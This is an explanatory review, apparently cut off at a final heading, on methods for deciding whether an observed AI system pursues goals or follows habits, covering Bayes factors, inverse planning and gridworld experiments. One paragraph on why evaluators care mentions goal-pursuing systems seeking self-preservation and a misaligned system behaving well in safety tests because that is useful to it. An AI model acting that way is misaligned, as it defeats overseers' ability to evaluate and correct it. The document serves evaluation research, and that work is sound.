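# Deciding Whether an Observed AI System Is Pursuing a Goal or Following Habits

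## Goals, habits and what an observer can see

Goal attribution means explaining what a system does by an outcome it is trying to bring about. People do this with one another and with animals, and philosophers, psychologists and economists have each built theories of it. AI safety researchers usually ask the narrower question of whether a trained system that keeps reaching the same result is choosing actions for their likely outcomes (the goal hypothesis) or giving fixed responses to cues, whatever the outcome is now worth (the habit hypothesis). The two can look identical as long as nothing changes. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that the field has no established way to attribute goals reliably.

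### A robot in a corridor

A robot drives down a corridor and turns left at a junction. Its charger has always stood on the left. An observer watches ten runs and sees the robot turn left each time. Is the robot heading for the charger, or does it just turn left at junctions?

A *policy* is the rule, possibly random, that maps what a system observes to what it does. Here it is one number, the probability of a left turn. A *reward function* (or utility function) represents what the system supposedly wants by assigning a number to each situation or outcome, such as 1 for reaching the charger and 0 for anything else. When reward arrives only after several choices, the quantity to compare is the *value* of each action, which is the total reward expected after taking it, usually with later rewards discounted. At a discount factor of 0.9 per step, a charger that the robot reaches on its third move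 has a value of 0.81 at the outset. Because value includes later rewards, a planner will cross two rooms with no reward to reach one that has it.

Real systems slip up, so a reward function needs a companion assumption about errors. *Noisy-rational choice* is the assumption that better actions are more likely but not certain. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, use a simple version in which the system takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and errs otherwise. Setting ε to 0.1 gives the robot a 0.9 chance of turning towards its charger. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, use the Boltzmann form:

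$$P(a)=\frac{\exp(\beta\,U(a))}{\sum_{a'}\exp(\beta\,U(a'))}$$

$U(a)$ is the expected utility of action $a$, and β sets how reliably the system picks the best action. At β = 0 the robot chooses at random, and as β grows, its error rate approaches zero. With rewards of 1 and 0, a β of about 2.2 (the natural logarithm of 9) again gives a 0.9 probability of turning towards the charger. The two versions give different probabilities when less is at stake. If the reward for reaching the charger is halved, the Boltzmann robot's probability of turning towards it falls to 0.75, while the other robot's stays at 0.9.

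Suppose the habit hypothesis also gives each left turn a probability of 0.9. The *likelihood* of a hypothesis is the probability it gives to the behaviour the observer saw. For ten left turns, that is 0.9 to the tenth power, about 0.35, under both hypotheses, so the *Bayes factor*, one likelihood divided by the other, is 1. The observer should therefore keep the probability she gave each hypothesis beforehand (the *prior*), even after a hundred more left turns.

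Then someone moves the charger to the right. The goal hypothesis now gives a left turn probability 0.1, and the habit hypothesis still gives it 0.9, so each further left turn favours habit by 9 to 1. Three in a row favour habit by 729 to 1. Multiplying the prior odds by this Bayes factor gives the new odds. An observer who began undecided is now more than 99.8% sure of the habit, and one who began at 99 to 1 in favour of the goal is now at about 7 to 1 against the goal.

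### Watching and intervening

The three turns were stronger evidence than the ten because somebody had changed the one thing on which the hypotheses differ. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses the same idea to define agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. Its counterexample is a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. The rock is optimal for reducing the flow of water, but it would not adapt to a wider pipe. The paper's positive example is a mouse between two squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, and ice sends the mouse the wrong way a quarter of the time, so going right gets the cheese with probability 0.7 and going left with probability 0.3. If the 0.9 is lowered to 0.1, these figures swap, and a mouse that is after cheese should change direction, provided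 it knows about the change.

The strength of the evidence depends heavily on that proviso. Suppose there is an even chance that the robot never registered the charger's move and would keep turning left to reach it. The goal hypothesis then gives three left turns a probability of about 0.365 (half of 0.729 plus half of 0.001), against 0.729 for habit, and the Bayes factor drops from 729 to about 2. In psychology, *Stimulus control of habits* (2023) raises a similar objection, that calling a response a habit because it failed to change means affirming a null hypothesis. A left turn after the move is evidence of habit only to the extent that a goal-pursuing robot would have turned right, so an evaluator has to establish separately that the system perceived the change and could act on it.

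Right turns are ambiguous too, because a robot trained to turn towards the green charging light also turns right when the charger and its light move. To detect that habit, the experimenter can move the light without the charger, or leave both in place and fill the battery beforehand so that the charger has no value. The second test follows the logic of outcome devaluation in animal experiments. Any single intervention exposes only the habits that depend on what it held fixed or separated.

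Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, a thermostat is not an agent, because it would keep switching as before if its heater were replaced with a cooler. The thermostat and its designers together are an agent, because the designers would have built it differently for a cooler. Similarly, most policies produced by reinforcement learning (training by reward) stop adapting once training ends, so the definition counts the training process as the agent. An evaluator usually has the frozen policy to examine. If that policy takes the charger's position as an input, it can still turn right when the charger is on the right, without any retraining. But the lack of further adaptation is a good reason to expect that some apparent purposes come from the training history and will disappear when conditions no longer resemble those in training.

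### Dennett's three stances

Much of this work descends from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. His *Intentional Systems* (1971) describes three ways to predict a chess computer's moves. An observer taking the *physical stance* works from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature. One taking the *design stance* ignores the hardware and assumes that the program will run as its designers intended. One taking the *intentional stance* treats the machine as rational, ascribes information and goals to it, and works out its best move. Dennett thought only the intentional stance was practical against the best programs of the day. The choice of stance depends on the observer's purpose. The intentional stance suits an opponent, the design stance suits someone redesigning the computer, and the physical stance suits someone repairing it.

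Orseau and colleagues use three examples from Dennett to compare mechanical descriptions with goal-based ones. Newtonian physics directly predicts the path of a falling stone, while saying that the stone "wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why the path is a parabola. For a thermostat, "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The policy network of AlphaGo, the go-playing program, can play at a high level even without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network is mostly a vast list of arbitrary-looking numbers, whereas "it wants to win at go" is very short. Yet the network is entirely reactive, taking in a board position and putting out a move. Whether a system counts as pursuing a goal or following habits therefore depends on which short description keeps predicting its behavior when circumstances change,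 not on whether it only reacts to inputs.

The intentional stance has the opposite problem, because it fits too many things. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) applies it to a lectern, which supposedly believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will not move. Dennett rules the lectern out because attributing beliefs and desires to it adds no predictive power, since everyone already knew what it would do and chose the desires to fit. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) similarly shows mathematically that every system can be interpreted as having goals and beliefs, though the interpretation may be trivial.

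The result applies to the corridor. A robot that keeps turning left after the charger has gone is perfectly pursuing the goal "be at the left-hand end". The 729 to 1 ratio is evidence against the charger being the goal, but not against a goal invented afterwards to fit the data. The observer therefore has to name the goal before the test.

McGregor and colleagues also insist that a mechanistic description and a goal-based one are two kinds of explanation of the same behaviour, not competing hypotheses. That seems right for complete descriptions, since a full wiring diagram of the robot is compatible with its seeking the charger. But the habit hypothesis is much more specific than "the robot has a mechanism", and it predicts different behaviour at the junction after the move than the charger hypothesis does.

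### Which goal, how strongly, and whether at all

People run together several questions about goals, and methods that answer one of them often get used for another.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is a family of machine-learning methods that try to identify which goal a system has by inferring a reward function from its policy or recorded behaviour. Given ten left turns, such a method might return "reach the charger" or "reach the left wall". It will return some goal, because "no goal" is not normally among the candidates. Orseau and colleagues make this complaint about earlier work on inferring people's intentions, which did not first settle whether to treat a system as an agent.

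MacDermott and colleagues separate the question of how strongly a goal explains a system's behaviour from the question of which goal it is. They measure the strength by how much better a goal predicts the system's actions than random choice would. Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because a robot that only has a habit of turning left scores as well on the charger goal as a robot pursuing the charger, as long as the charger stays on the left.

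Whether a goal explanation is warranted depends on how it compares with the best explanation that doesn't involve a goal. Orseau and colleagues calculate this comparison, labelling the two alternatives "agent" and "device". In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett offers a qualitative test, on which a goal explanation is justified when it unifies behaviour that no single mechanism unifies. One mechanism accounts for everything a thermostat does. But when an animal gets food in many different ways, in response to many different sensory inputs, physiology is unlikely to show anything that those behaviours share apart from the food. To apply this test to the robot, an observer would look for variety in its behaviour, such as different routes, different starting points, and perhaps different chargers.

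### Predicting with a goal and finding one inside

Suppose the robot passes every such test. It follows the charger around, takes detours, and ignores the charger when its battery is full. We can then predict its behaviour well by attributing the charger goal to it. To say that something inside the robot represents the charger as a thing to reach is to make a separate claim about its mechanism.

In 1971 Dennett declined to say that the chess computer "really" has beliefs and desires. In 1981 he distinguished two claims. The first is that the intentional stance picks out a real pattern in behaviour, which he thought beyond doubt for people. The second is that a roughly matching pattern inside the brain produces the pattern in behaviour, and he found the reasons for this good but not overwhelming. Testing the second claim requires looking inside the system. *Interpreting systems as solving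 POMDPs* (2022) proposes a formal check for decision problems in which a system sees only part of its situation. The check is whether the system's internal states change as beliefs should under Bayes' rule, and whether its actions are optimal given those beliefs and the goal.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that either approach measures an objective property. On their view, a goal-directedness score measures only how well a formal model fits a system. They also trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two artificial tasks, and found that a classifier given the raw weights did no better than chance at identifying which task a network had learned. They infer that networks do not encode goals directly, but results from the raw weights of such simple networks are limited evidence for so broad a claim. Arghal and colleagues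 examined the internal activity of a language-model agent as it navigated a grid, and recovered a coarse map that included the goal's location. The agent's actions were broadly consistent with the map, which suggests that it used the map to choose them, but a network can also contain information that does not affect its choices.

Dennett's answer on objectivity still looks adequate. An observer can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but whether its predictions succeed is a matter of fact. The stance's weakness for safety work is that all its recorded successes come from situations that somebody has already staged. An evaluator who must predict behavior in situations she cannot stage also has a reason to care about the system's mechanism.

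### Why an evaluator cares

In 1890 William James contrasted iron filings with Romeo, in a passage reproduced in The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren*. Filings drawn toward a magnet stay pressed against a card placed in the way, but Romeo climbs over a wall between him and Juliet, because his end is fixed and "the path may be modified indefinitely". Similarly, if a crate blocks the left branch of the corridor, a robot following a habit drives into it, while a robot trying to reach the charger backs up and looks for another way round or another charger.

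Whether an unwanted behavior comes from a goal or a habit affects whether blocking it will work. Removing one tool or permission may stop a habit, but a system that competently pursues a goal may find a substitute. Kenton and colleagues add that goal-pursuing systems may seek resources and self-preservation as means to other ends. Arghal and colleagues add that a system with misaligned goals could behave well in a safety test because doing so is useful to it. Habits can also be dangerous, as with a left-turning robot in a building with a stairwell on the left. Failures caused by habits are easier to anticipate, however, because they repeat a known response in the wrong place.

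The same system can pursue goals and follow habits. *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, a 2013 review, counts behaviour as goal-directed when it reflects knowledge of an action's consequences and the subject desires the outcome at the moment of choice. *Bad habits–good goals?* (2024), however, places any given response on a continuum between goal-directed and habitual control. Artificial agents can also show this mixture. Arghal and colleagues' grid-world agent reliably reached its goal but was still drawn to a useless key.

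A comparison between pure habit and pure goal pursuit can miss a mixture of the two. Suppose the robot acts from habit on 70% of runs and heads for the charger on the other 30%. With the charger on the right, it turns left with probability 0.66. If ten of these runs produce six left turns and four right turns, the Bayes factor favours pure habit over pure goal pursuit by 81 to 1. But the mixture makes those ten turns about 21 times as likely as pure habit does.

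## Inferring which goal an agent has: inverse planning

An observer who has decided to treat a system as pursuing a goal can use inverse planning to work out which one. Planning finds actions that achieve a given goal, and inverse planning reverses this by inferring which goal would have led a planner to choose the observed actions. Much of the later work builds on the version in *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009), a theory of how people make sense of one another's behaviour.

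### A maze with three destinations

The observer begins by listing the goals the agent might have. For each goal, she works out what every available move would cost, counting the move itself and the shortest route onward from there. The Boltzmann rule then turns these costs into probabilities, with cheaper moves more likely. Multiplying the probabilities of the moves she actually saw gives the likelihood of the goal. She multiplies that by the goal's prior and divides by the total over all the goals, so that the results add up to 1:

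$$P(g\mid a_1,\dots,a_n)=\frac{P(g)\prod_i P(a_i\mid s_i,g)}{\sum_{g'}P(g')\prod_i P(a_i\mid s_i,g')}$$

Here $g$ is a goal, $a_i$ is the agent's $i$-th move and $s_i$ is the situation in which it made that move. The result is the *posterior*, the probability of the goal after seeing the behaviour.

Suppose a robot stands in a narrow passage to the left of a wall. It can reach the open floor on the right by going up around the end of the wall or down through a gap in it. On the right are a charger at the top, a shelf halfway down and a workbench at the bottom. Each step has a reward of −1, β is 1, and the observer considers the three destinations equally likely. She sees the robot go up, take two steps along the top, turn down and arrive at the shelf.

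| Goal | Steps needed if it starts up | Steps needed if it starts down | Probability of starting up | Posterior after the first move | Posterior after it turns down | Posterior at the shelf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charger | 4 | 8 | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| Shelf | 5 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Workbench | 7 | 5 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

The first move makes the workbench less likely because a robot heading there would probably have used the gap. Turning down has a probability of only 0.11 if the robot is heading for the charger, compared with 0.79 for either of the other two goals, and the shelf becomes the most probable goal. The result also depends on the prior. An observer who knew that the battery was low, and therefore began at 80% for the charger, would still put the charger at 65% after the robot turned down.

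Suppose instead that the robot has no destination and just keeps the wall on its right. From the same starting point it goes up, round the end of the wall, down past the shelf, back through the gap and round again, until the battery runs out. Its first five moves are the same as those in the table, so the observer is 86% sure that its goal is the shelf, even though it has no destination. She can't detect the mistake from the calculation, because it compares the three goals only with one another. As the laps go on, the path fits all three goals badly, but dividing by the total removes that information.

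### What people see in moving shapes

People also find goals where there are none. Heider and Simmel (1944), in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, showed students a film of about two and a half minutes in which cardboard cut-outs of a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc moved around a rectangle with an opening flap. They asked 34 students to "write down what happened in the picture". Only one described it almost entirely in geometrical terms, and even she ended up calling the large triangle "he". The rest saw living beings, mostly people, and 19 told a connected story. The experimenters told a second group of 36 to treat the shapes as people. In that group, 35 described the large triangle as aggressive or in similar words, and half said that two men were fighting over a woman.

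These students were arguably right in a way, since somebody had arranged the movements to look like a chase and a fight. The third group is more telling because its 44 students watched the film backwards, so nobody had designed the sequence they saw. All but two still described human actions. But their stories varied much more, and the questionnaire had asked them what "kind of a person" each shape was, which must have encouraged such answers. Heider and Simmel wanted to know which features of the movement produced these interpretations, not whether the interpretations were correct.

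Efficiency seems to be one such feature, and infants are sensitive to it before they can talk. In *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues (1995) used habituation, in which infants watch a scene until they lose interest and experimenters then test which changes regain their attention. They concluded that 12-month-olds treat movement through space as the goal-directed behaviour of a rational agent. In Baker and colleagues' summary of this research, infants who have seen a shape take an efficient route to a goal expect it to take the most efficient route again when the surroundings change. For example, they expect it to go straight if a barrier that forced a detour is gone. Infants could also infer the surroundings, the action or the goal from the other two.

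This doesn't require infants to think about minds. *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998) reports similar abilities in 9-month-olds watching an abstract animated figure, and distinguishes two answers to why the chicken crossed the road: "to get to the other side" and "it wanted to be on the other side". It proposes that infants begin with the first kind of explanation and later extend it to the second. Liu and Spelke (2016) still considered the ability's origins an open question. Basic inverse planning gives the first kind of explanation, since it needs only surroundings, actions and a goal.

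Baker and colleagues tested whether adults' judgements follow the calculation in detail. Sixteen people watched a dot move through a simple maze with three marked goals and a wall, which was solid in some mazes and had a gap in others. Each of the 99 clips paused partway, and participants rated how likely each goal was. The researchers compared the ratings with three inverse planners. One assumed a single fixed goal, one allowed for the goal to change on the way, and one allowed for a stop at a subgoal. They also compared the ratings with a much simpler rule, which takes the goal to be whatever the dot has most recently moved towards.

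| Model | Correlation with ratings made during the movement | Correlation with ratings made looking back |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Goal may change | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Subgoals allowed | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Most recent movement only | 0.96 | 0.91 |

The second column comes from another 16 people, who saw a longer path and judged what the dot's goal had been at an earlier point. The planner with changeable goals did best in both experiments, but in the first it beat the simple rule by only 0.01, because the two made similar predictions for most clips. Better evidence comes from clips in which the dot had gone round the wall despite the gap, and its latest steps fitted two goals equally well. People rated the upper goal nearly twice as likely as the lower one, apparently because they reasoned that a dot heading for the lower goal would have gone through the gap. The simple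 rule gave the two goals almost equal ratings because it ignores the earlier part of the path.

In the first experiment, the fixed-goal planner did best with the noise parameter β at 0.5, while the other models did best at 2 or above. Because the fixed-goal planner allowed only one goal, it could account for detours only as mistakes. A low fitted β can therefore mean either that the agent is careless or that the observer's list of possible explanations lacks the right one.

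These correlations are good evidence about people's judgements, but they don't show that people, or the models that agree with them, are right about the agent. The experimenters told participants in the first experiment that the dots were intelligent aliens, each heading for a goal, so participants didn't have to judge whether a dot had a goal at all. Baker and colleagues list that judgement among possible extensions of their framework. Heider and Simmel's students readily attributed goals to cardboard shapes, so a method that reproduced human judgement perfectly would presumably also attribute goals to things that have none.

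### Agents that plan badly

Real agents make mistakes, and people can often tell what someone wanted even when the attempt fails. Boltzmann noise models these mistakes poorly, because it describes an agent that has worked out the best route from everywhere and then occasionally chooses the wrong action. This leaves out mistakes that come from not planning far enough ahead.

In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) attribute an agent's mistakes to its planning. The agent they model searches ahead through a limited, randomly drawn number of situations, carries out the resulting partial plan, and plans again when the plan runs out or something unexpected happens. The observer keeps several guesses, each pairing a goal with a partial plan. As she sees new moves, she extends the plans and gives more weight to the guesses that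 predicted those moves. This also saves work because she doesn't have to solve the whole problem for every goal in advance.

One test domain is a maze with three coloured gems behind locked doors, where each key works only once. An agent that uses a key too early can lock itself out permanently. In a pilot study, eight people judged the agent's goal on ten runs, six of which involved inefficient or failed plans. The limited-planning model's judgements correlated with theirs at 0.89, against 0.51 for a version of inverse reinforcement learning with Boltzmann noise. Much of the difference came from how the models handled backtracking. When the agent turned round to fetch a second key, people and the limited-planning model stopped judging the gem it had seemed to be after as the likely goal. The Boltzmann model still favoured that gem, because it treats undoing a move as ordinary random error.

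Unlike the correlations with human judgement, the accuracy tests had a known right answer. Three-quarters of the way through a run, the limited-planning method ranked the true gem first in 74% of cases. The ordinary Boltzmann method did so in 33%, which is chance with three gems, because its calculations had not converged. A Boltzmann method that could look at the recorded paths in advance scored 80%, so the gap between 74% and 33% is due at least as much to computation as to a better model of how agents err. The inefficient runs were also generated by the same model that the limited-planning method assumes. On runs by five real people, the limited-planning method scored an encouraging 79% in the gem maze and 73% in a block-stacking task, but it scored only 43% when the blocks were stacked by a planner with a much cruder estimate of its distance from the goal.

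*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) added two more sources of error. An agent may briefly confuse its goal with a similar one, as when someone stacking lettered blocks to spell "pear" builds "paer" instead. It may also carry out the wrong action despite having a good plan. The researchers compared the full model with the Boltzmann model and with versions that each left out one type of mistake. They used 16 runs in each of two domains, and designed the runs so that particular mistakes were the most likely explanation.

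The full model's correlation with people's average judgement was 0.87 in the gem maze (18 people) and 0.86 in the word task (27 people). Its clearest successes were with failures that could not be undone. When an agent spent its key on the first of two doors to the red gem, people saw at once that it wanted that gem, although it could no longer get there. The Boltzmann model's estimate shifted towards the yellow gem, the only one still within reach. In the word task, its estimate also shifted towards "reap" when the agent spelled "paer", because "reap" needs fewer moves from there than "pear". But the Boltzmann model did slightly better than the full model on slips of action in the maze, and it did well on planning mistakes in the word task. Those took only a move or two to correct, so random noise explained them adequately.

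These repairs can make it harder to tell goals from habits. An observer who allows for forgetfulness, confusion and clumsiness can recognise the goal behind a failed attempt, but she can also fit a goal to much more behaviour that has none. A robot that drives into a crate on the way to the charger might be following a habit, or it might be planning only one step ahead. Bayes' rule penalises this flexibility, because a model that allows more behaviours must give each one less probability. But the penalty can count in favour of a habit only if the observer includes habits among the hypotheses she compares.

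### Observers that learn their own explanations

The observer can instead learn from examples, without being given a theory of planning. Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, trained a neural network to watch an agent in a few small grid-worlds and predict how the agent would behave in another. Some populations of agents moved with fixed probabilities regardless of their surroundings, some planned optimal routes to a favourite object, and some were neural networks trained by reward.

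The observer did not have to infer a reward function, so agents without goals posed no special difficulty. Its predictions for the agents with fixed probabilities came close to the best possible Bayesian prediction. It also learned from 120 trained networks and then predicted the behaviour of 120 others. Some of these networks were blind, some could see nearby squares but had no memory, and some had both sight and memory. All had learned from the same kind of reward, given for reaching one location and then a preferred object, but the observer predicted that blind agents would carry on until they hit a wall and that agents with sight and memory would look for the first location.

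It also split the sighted agents without memory into two groups the researchers had not known about, one that explored by following the right-hand wall and one that followed the left. These agents resemble the wall-following robot, except that they learned from reward. An observer who considered only destinations as explanations would have missed their rule.

This was possible because the observers had a large population of similar agents to learn from. Observers trained on nearly deterministic agents predicted other nearly deterministic agents better than erratic ones, and vice versa. In effect, the training population became the prior. An evaluator with a single new system has no obvious population to use, and if she trains the observer on older systems, she is assuming that the new one resembles them.

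Large language models seem to offer a way round this, because they already contain a lot of knowledge about what people and programs do. In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) gave four of them standard problems from automated planning. Each problem listed the possible goals, about 14 on average, and a share of the actions from a plan for one of them. The researchers compared the models with a conventional program that looks for *landmarks*, actions that any plan for a given goal must include, and picks the goal with the largest fraction of its landmarks already seen.

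| Observer | True goal among its top choices, 10% of actions seen | True goal among its top choices, all actions seen |
|---|---|---|
| Landmark program | 45% | 99% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67% | 97% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 45% |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3% | 25% |

GPT-OSS-20B's lead at 10% is less impressive than it looks, because an answer counted as correct if the true goal was anywhere among those tied for first place, and this model put 4.9 goals there on average, compared with 1.3 for the landmark program. GPT-4o's results are more worrying for anyone hoping to use a language model as an evaluator. Seeing the whole plan barely helped it, which suggests that it was judging which goals were plausible in general and making little use of what the agent did. The models gave reasons for their answers only after giving the scores, so the reasons may not describe how they chose the scores.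 None of the systems was tested on an agent whose goal was missing from the list, or on an agent with no goal. Only four models were tested, two of them small, and stronger ones have since appeared.

### Short scripts in place of goals

*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct challenge to goal-based explanation in this line of work. It starts from the idea that people often predict what others will do without considering their goals. For example, you can predict what a pedestrian will do at a crossing if you know the routine of waiting for the green light and then walking. Jha and colleagues therefore explain behaviour with short computer programs, using a method they call ROTE.

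ROTE gives a language model a record of an agent's observations and actions, and the model writes a set of Python programs, typically 30, that might have produced those actions. The prompt instructs the model to assume that the agent switches between a few internal states in response to cues, even if the real agent is planning. ROTE then scores the programs by Bayes' rule. A program's prior is the probability with which the language model wrote it, and its likelihood depends on how many of the agent's actions it gets right, with a small allowance for error at each step. To predict the next action, ROTE runs the programs and takes a vote weighted by their posteriors. The calculation is the same as in inverse planning, except that the hypotheses are programs instead of goals.

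The first test used ten hand-written agents in a grid-world with coloured blocks. Most patrolled in fixed patterns, such as clockwise along the walls or up and down, while three used a search algorithm, for instance to carry a green block to a corner. In a second test, ten people acted out the same ten routines. A third used a household simulator in which language-model agents did chores such as tidying toys, and the task was to predict which tool the agent would use next. The researchers compared ROTE with AutoToM, an inverse-planning method in which a language model proposes beliefs and goals and a Bayesian calculation chooses among them. They also asked language models to predict the next action directly. Each figure below is a method's best result across three small language models and, for ROTE, four ways of prompting.

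| Method | Scripted agents, next ten actions | People, next ten actions | Language-model agents, next tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROTE | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| AutoToM | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Direct prediction | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.33 |

ROTE beat an inverse planner that was hardly working, so this result doesn't establish that scripts predict actions better than goals do. Random guessing would score about 0.17 in the grid-world, which has six actions, and about 0.05 in the simulator, which has 19. AutoToM was therefore close to chance on all three tests. With two of the three language models it scored exactly zero every time, probably because it failed to produce usable answers. The tests don't show how ROTE would compare with a working inverse planner. The choice of agents also favoured scripts, since most of the ten were following one.

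After watching a scripted agent for 20 steps in one grid, ROTE predicted its next ten actions in a different grid better than the other methods did, though less well than in the original grid. This is a reasonable test of whether a script captures a rule and not just a path. Overall, ROTE predicted people's behaviour about as well as 25 human volunteers did, although the volunteers had seen three extra example runs. ROTE tended to do better than the volunteers on repetitive routines, while they did better when the person being watched had an aim, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. In the household simulator, forcing the programs into a strict format of states and transitions made predictions much worse, and Jha and colleagues suggest that inverse planning may suit such cases better. These findings fit the idea that some behaviour is best described by a routine and some by a goal.

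The programs ROTE infers can describe either habits or the pursuit of goals. Python can express a fixed patrol, but it can also express "find the shortest route to the nearest green block", and an agent running that program is pursuing a goal by any ordinary standard. Somebody therefore has to read a program before its high posterior can favour the habit hypothesis. One of the printed examples from the household tests is a plain list of cues and responses: explore if that tool is available, otherwise pick something up, otherwise put something down. But the agents in those tests had been given chores to complete. Even if such a list predicts their actions well, it doesn't show that they were acting from habit, just as the table's 86% doesn't show that the wall-following robot was seeking shelves. Jha and colleagues aim to recover the decision process behind an agent's behaviour, but their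 tests measure how well ROTE predicts actions.

Still, adding a script to the list lets the observer test it against the goals. In the maze, the robot's five moves have a probability of 0.59 under the program "keep the wall on your right", with a 10% allowance for error at each step, and 0.24 under the shelf goal. The Bayes factor of about 2.5 in favour of the script is weak evidence, which a strong prior for the shelf could easily outweigh. But the observer can now watch whether the robot stops at the shelf, as it should if the shelf is its goal, or goes straight past, as it should if it is following the wall.

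## Comparing goal and habit explanations by Bayes' rule

The comparison between the wall-following script and the shelf goal used one habit, one goal and an error rate chosen in advance. An evaluator usually knows none of these. Orseau and colleagues therefore average separately over many habits ("devices") and many goal-seeking "agents", then compare the two averages by Bayes' rule.

### Averaging over habits and goals

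Both averages are *mixtures*. Every member of a mixture has a prior weight, the weights add up to 1, and the likelihood of the mixture is the weighted sum of its members' likelihoods. Orseau and colleagues give each mixture a prior probability of one half. If $M_g$ is the likelihood of the observed actions under the mixture of agents, and $M_d$ their likelihood under the mixture of devices, then

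$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{behaviour})=\frac{M_g}{M_g+M_d}$$

The test world is a grid with walls and four balloons of different colours. A yellow triangle moves through it, going up, down, left or right. A device is a table that gives a move for each *context*, which consists of the triangle's last move and whatever is in the cell in front of it: a wall, nothing, or a balloon of one of the four colours. There are 24 contexts and about 280 trillion possible tables. One of these tables makes the triangle follow the walls, going straight ahead until there is a wall in front and then turning.

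A device can also respond unreliably. Within each context, Orseau and colleagues treat every set of probabilities for the possible actions as equally likely beforehand. Averaging over all of them gives

$$M_d=\prod_{c}\frac{(A-1)!\,\prod_i T_{c,i}!}{(T_c+A-1)!}$$

where $A$ is the number of possible actions, $T_c$ is how often context $c$ came up, and $T_{c,i}$ is how often the system responded to it with action $i$. With four actions, the first response in a new context always has probability 1/4. If the triangle keeps giving that response, its probability rises to 2/5, then 3/6, then 4/7.

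For the agents, the observer works out the best moves from every position for each goal, using the full map. Each agent errs at some rate ε, as the robot in the corridor did. Since nobody knows this rate, Orseau and colleagues average over every value from 0 to 1, which gives, for a goal $u$,

$$P(\text{actions}\mid u)=\left(\prod_{\text{best moves}}\frac{1}{b_k}\right)\left(\prod_{\text{other moves}}\frac{1}{A-b_k}\right)\frac{1}{T+1}\binom{T}{T_u}^{-1}$$

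Here $T$ is the number of steps, $T_u$ is the number of steps that were best moves for that goal, and $b_k$ is the number of best moves available at step $k$. $M_g$ is the average of this quantity over the goals. In the experiments, the goals are the four balloons, weighted equally.

The corridor has two actions and one candidate goal, so both formulas are easy to work by hand. Ten left turns with the charger on the left have a likelihood of 1/11 under either hypothesis, so the Bayes factor is again 1. After the charger moves to the right, three more left turns favour habit by 286 to 1. The earlier figure was 729 to 1 because the observer knew that the robot erred only 10% of the time. Now she doesn't know the error rate, so she has to allow for a robot that wants the charger but is very unreliable.

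The factor of 286 also depends on assuming that the robot's habit ignores where the charger is. If the charger's position is part of the context, the habit hypothesis has a separate unknown response for each position, and the factor falls to 91. The assumption matters more if the robot turns to the right after the move. Three right turns favour the goal by 286 to 1 over a habit that ignores the charger's position, but by only about 3 to 1 over a habit that may respond to it.

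When there are only two actions, averaging over every error rate gives a robot that always turns away from the charger the same likelihood as one that always turns towards it, because an error rate near 1 fits its behaviour very well. An evaluator could avoid this by capping the error rate at one half. With four actions the problem mostly disappears, because several of them are usually wrong.

### Results in the gridworld

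The scores below are negative log likelihoods (the natural logarithm of the likelihood, with its sign reversed), so lower is better. A score 2.3 lower than the other corresponds to odds of about 10 to 1 for the explanation with the lower score. The last column gives the odds calculated from the two scores.

| Path of the triangle | Score as device | Score as agent | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Over 200 million to 1 for device |
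| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | About 940 to 1 for agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon by a slow route | 83.53 | 72.04 | About 98,000 to 1 for agent |
| Turns whenever it faces a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | About 110 billion to 1 for device |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | About 12 to 1 for device |

The first device score is roughly what the formula gives for a triangle circling a small square. The triangle meets four contexts, and if it gives the same response six times in each, the likelihood is 1/84 per context and the total score is 17.7. None of the balloons explains the path, and the agent mixture's score of 37.48 is worse than the 34.7 an observer would get by giving every move a probability of 1/4.

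The wall-following result is the most encouraging one. Inverse planning was 86% sure that the wall-following robot in the maze wanted the shelf, because it had only destinations to choose from. Once tables of responses are among the hypotheses, a similar path counts overwhelmingly against a goal. (For this path, Orseau and colleagues print an agent posterior that doesn't match their own likelihoods. It would imply odds of about 31 million to 1, which leaves the verdict unchanged.)

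The odds don't measure how purposeful a path is. The slow route to the blue balloon took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, yet its odds in favour of the agent are about 100 times those of the direct route to the magenta balloon. Orseau and colleagues explain that the blue balloon is hard to reach, which makes up for the inefficiency. The longer path also has many more moves on which the two mixtures can differ.

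For the random path, the posterior probability of a device is 92%. But giving each of the 100 moves a probability of 1/4 would score 138.6, beating the device mixture by at least 20 to 1. Uniform random choice is one of the devices, but it shares the mixture's weight with many others. The 92% therefore means only that the device mixture predicted the moves less badly than the agent mixture did.

### When the goal can change

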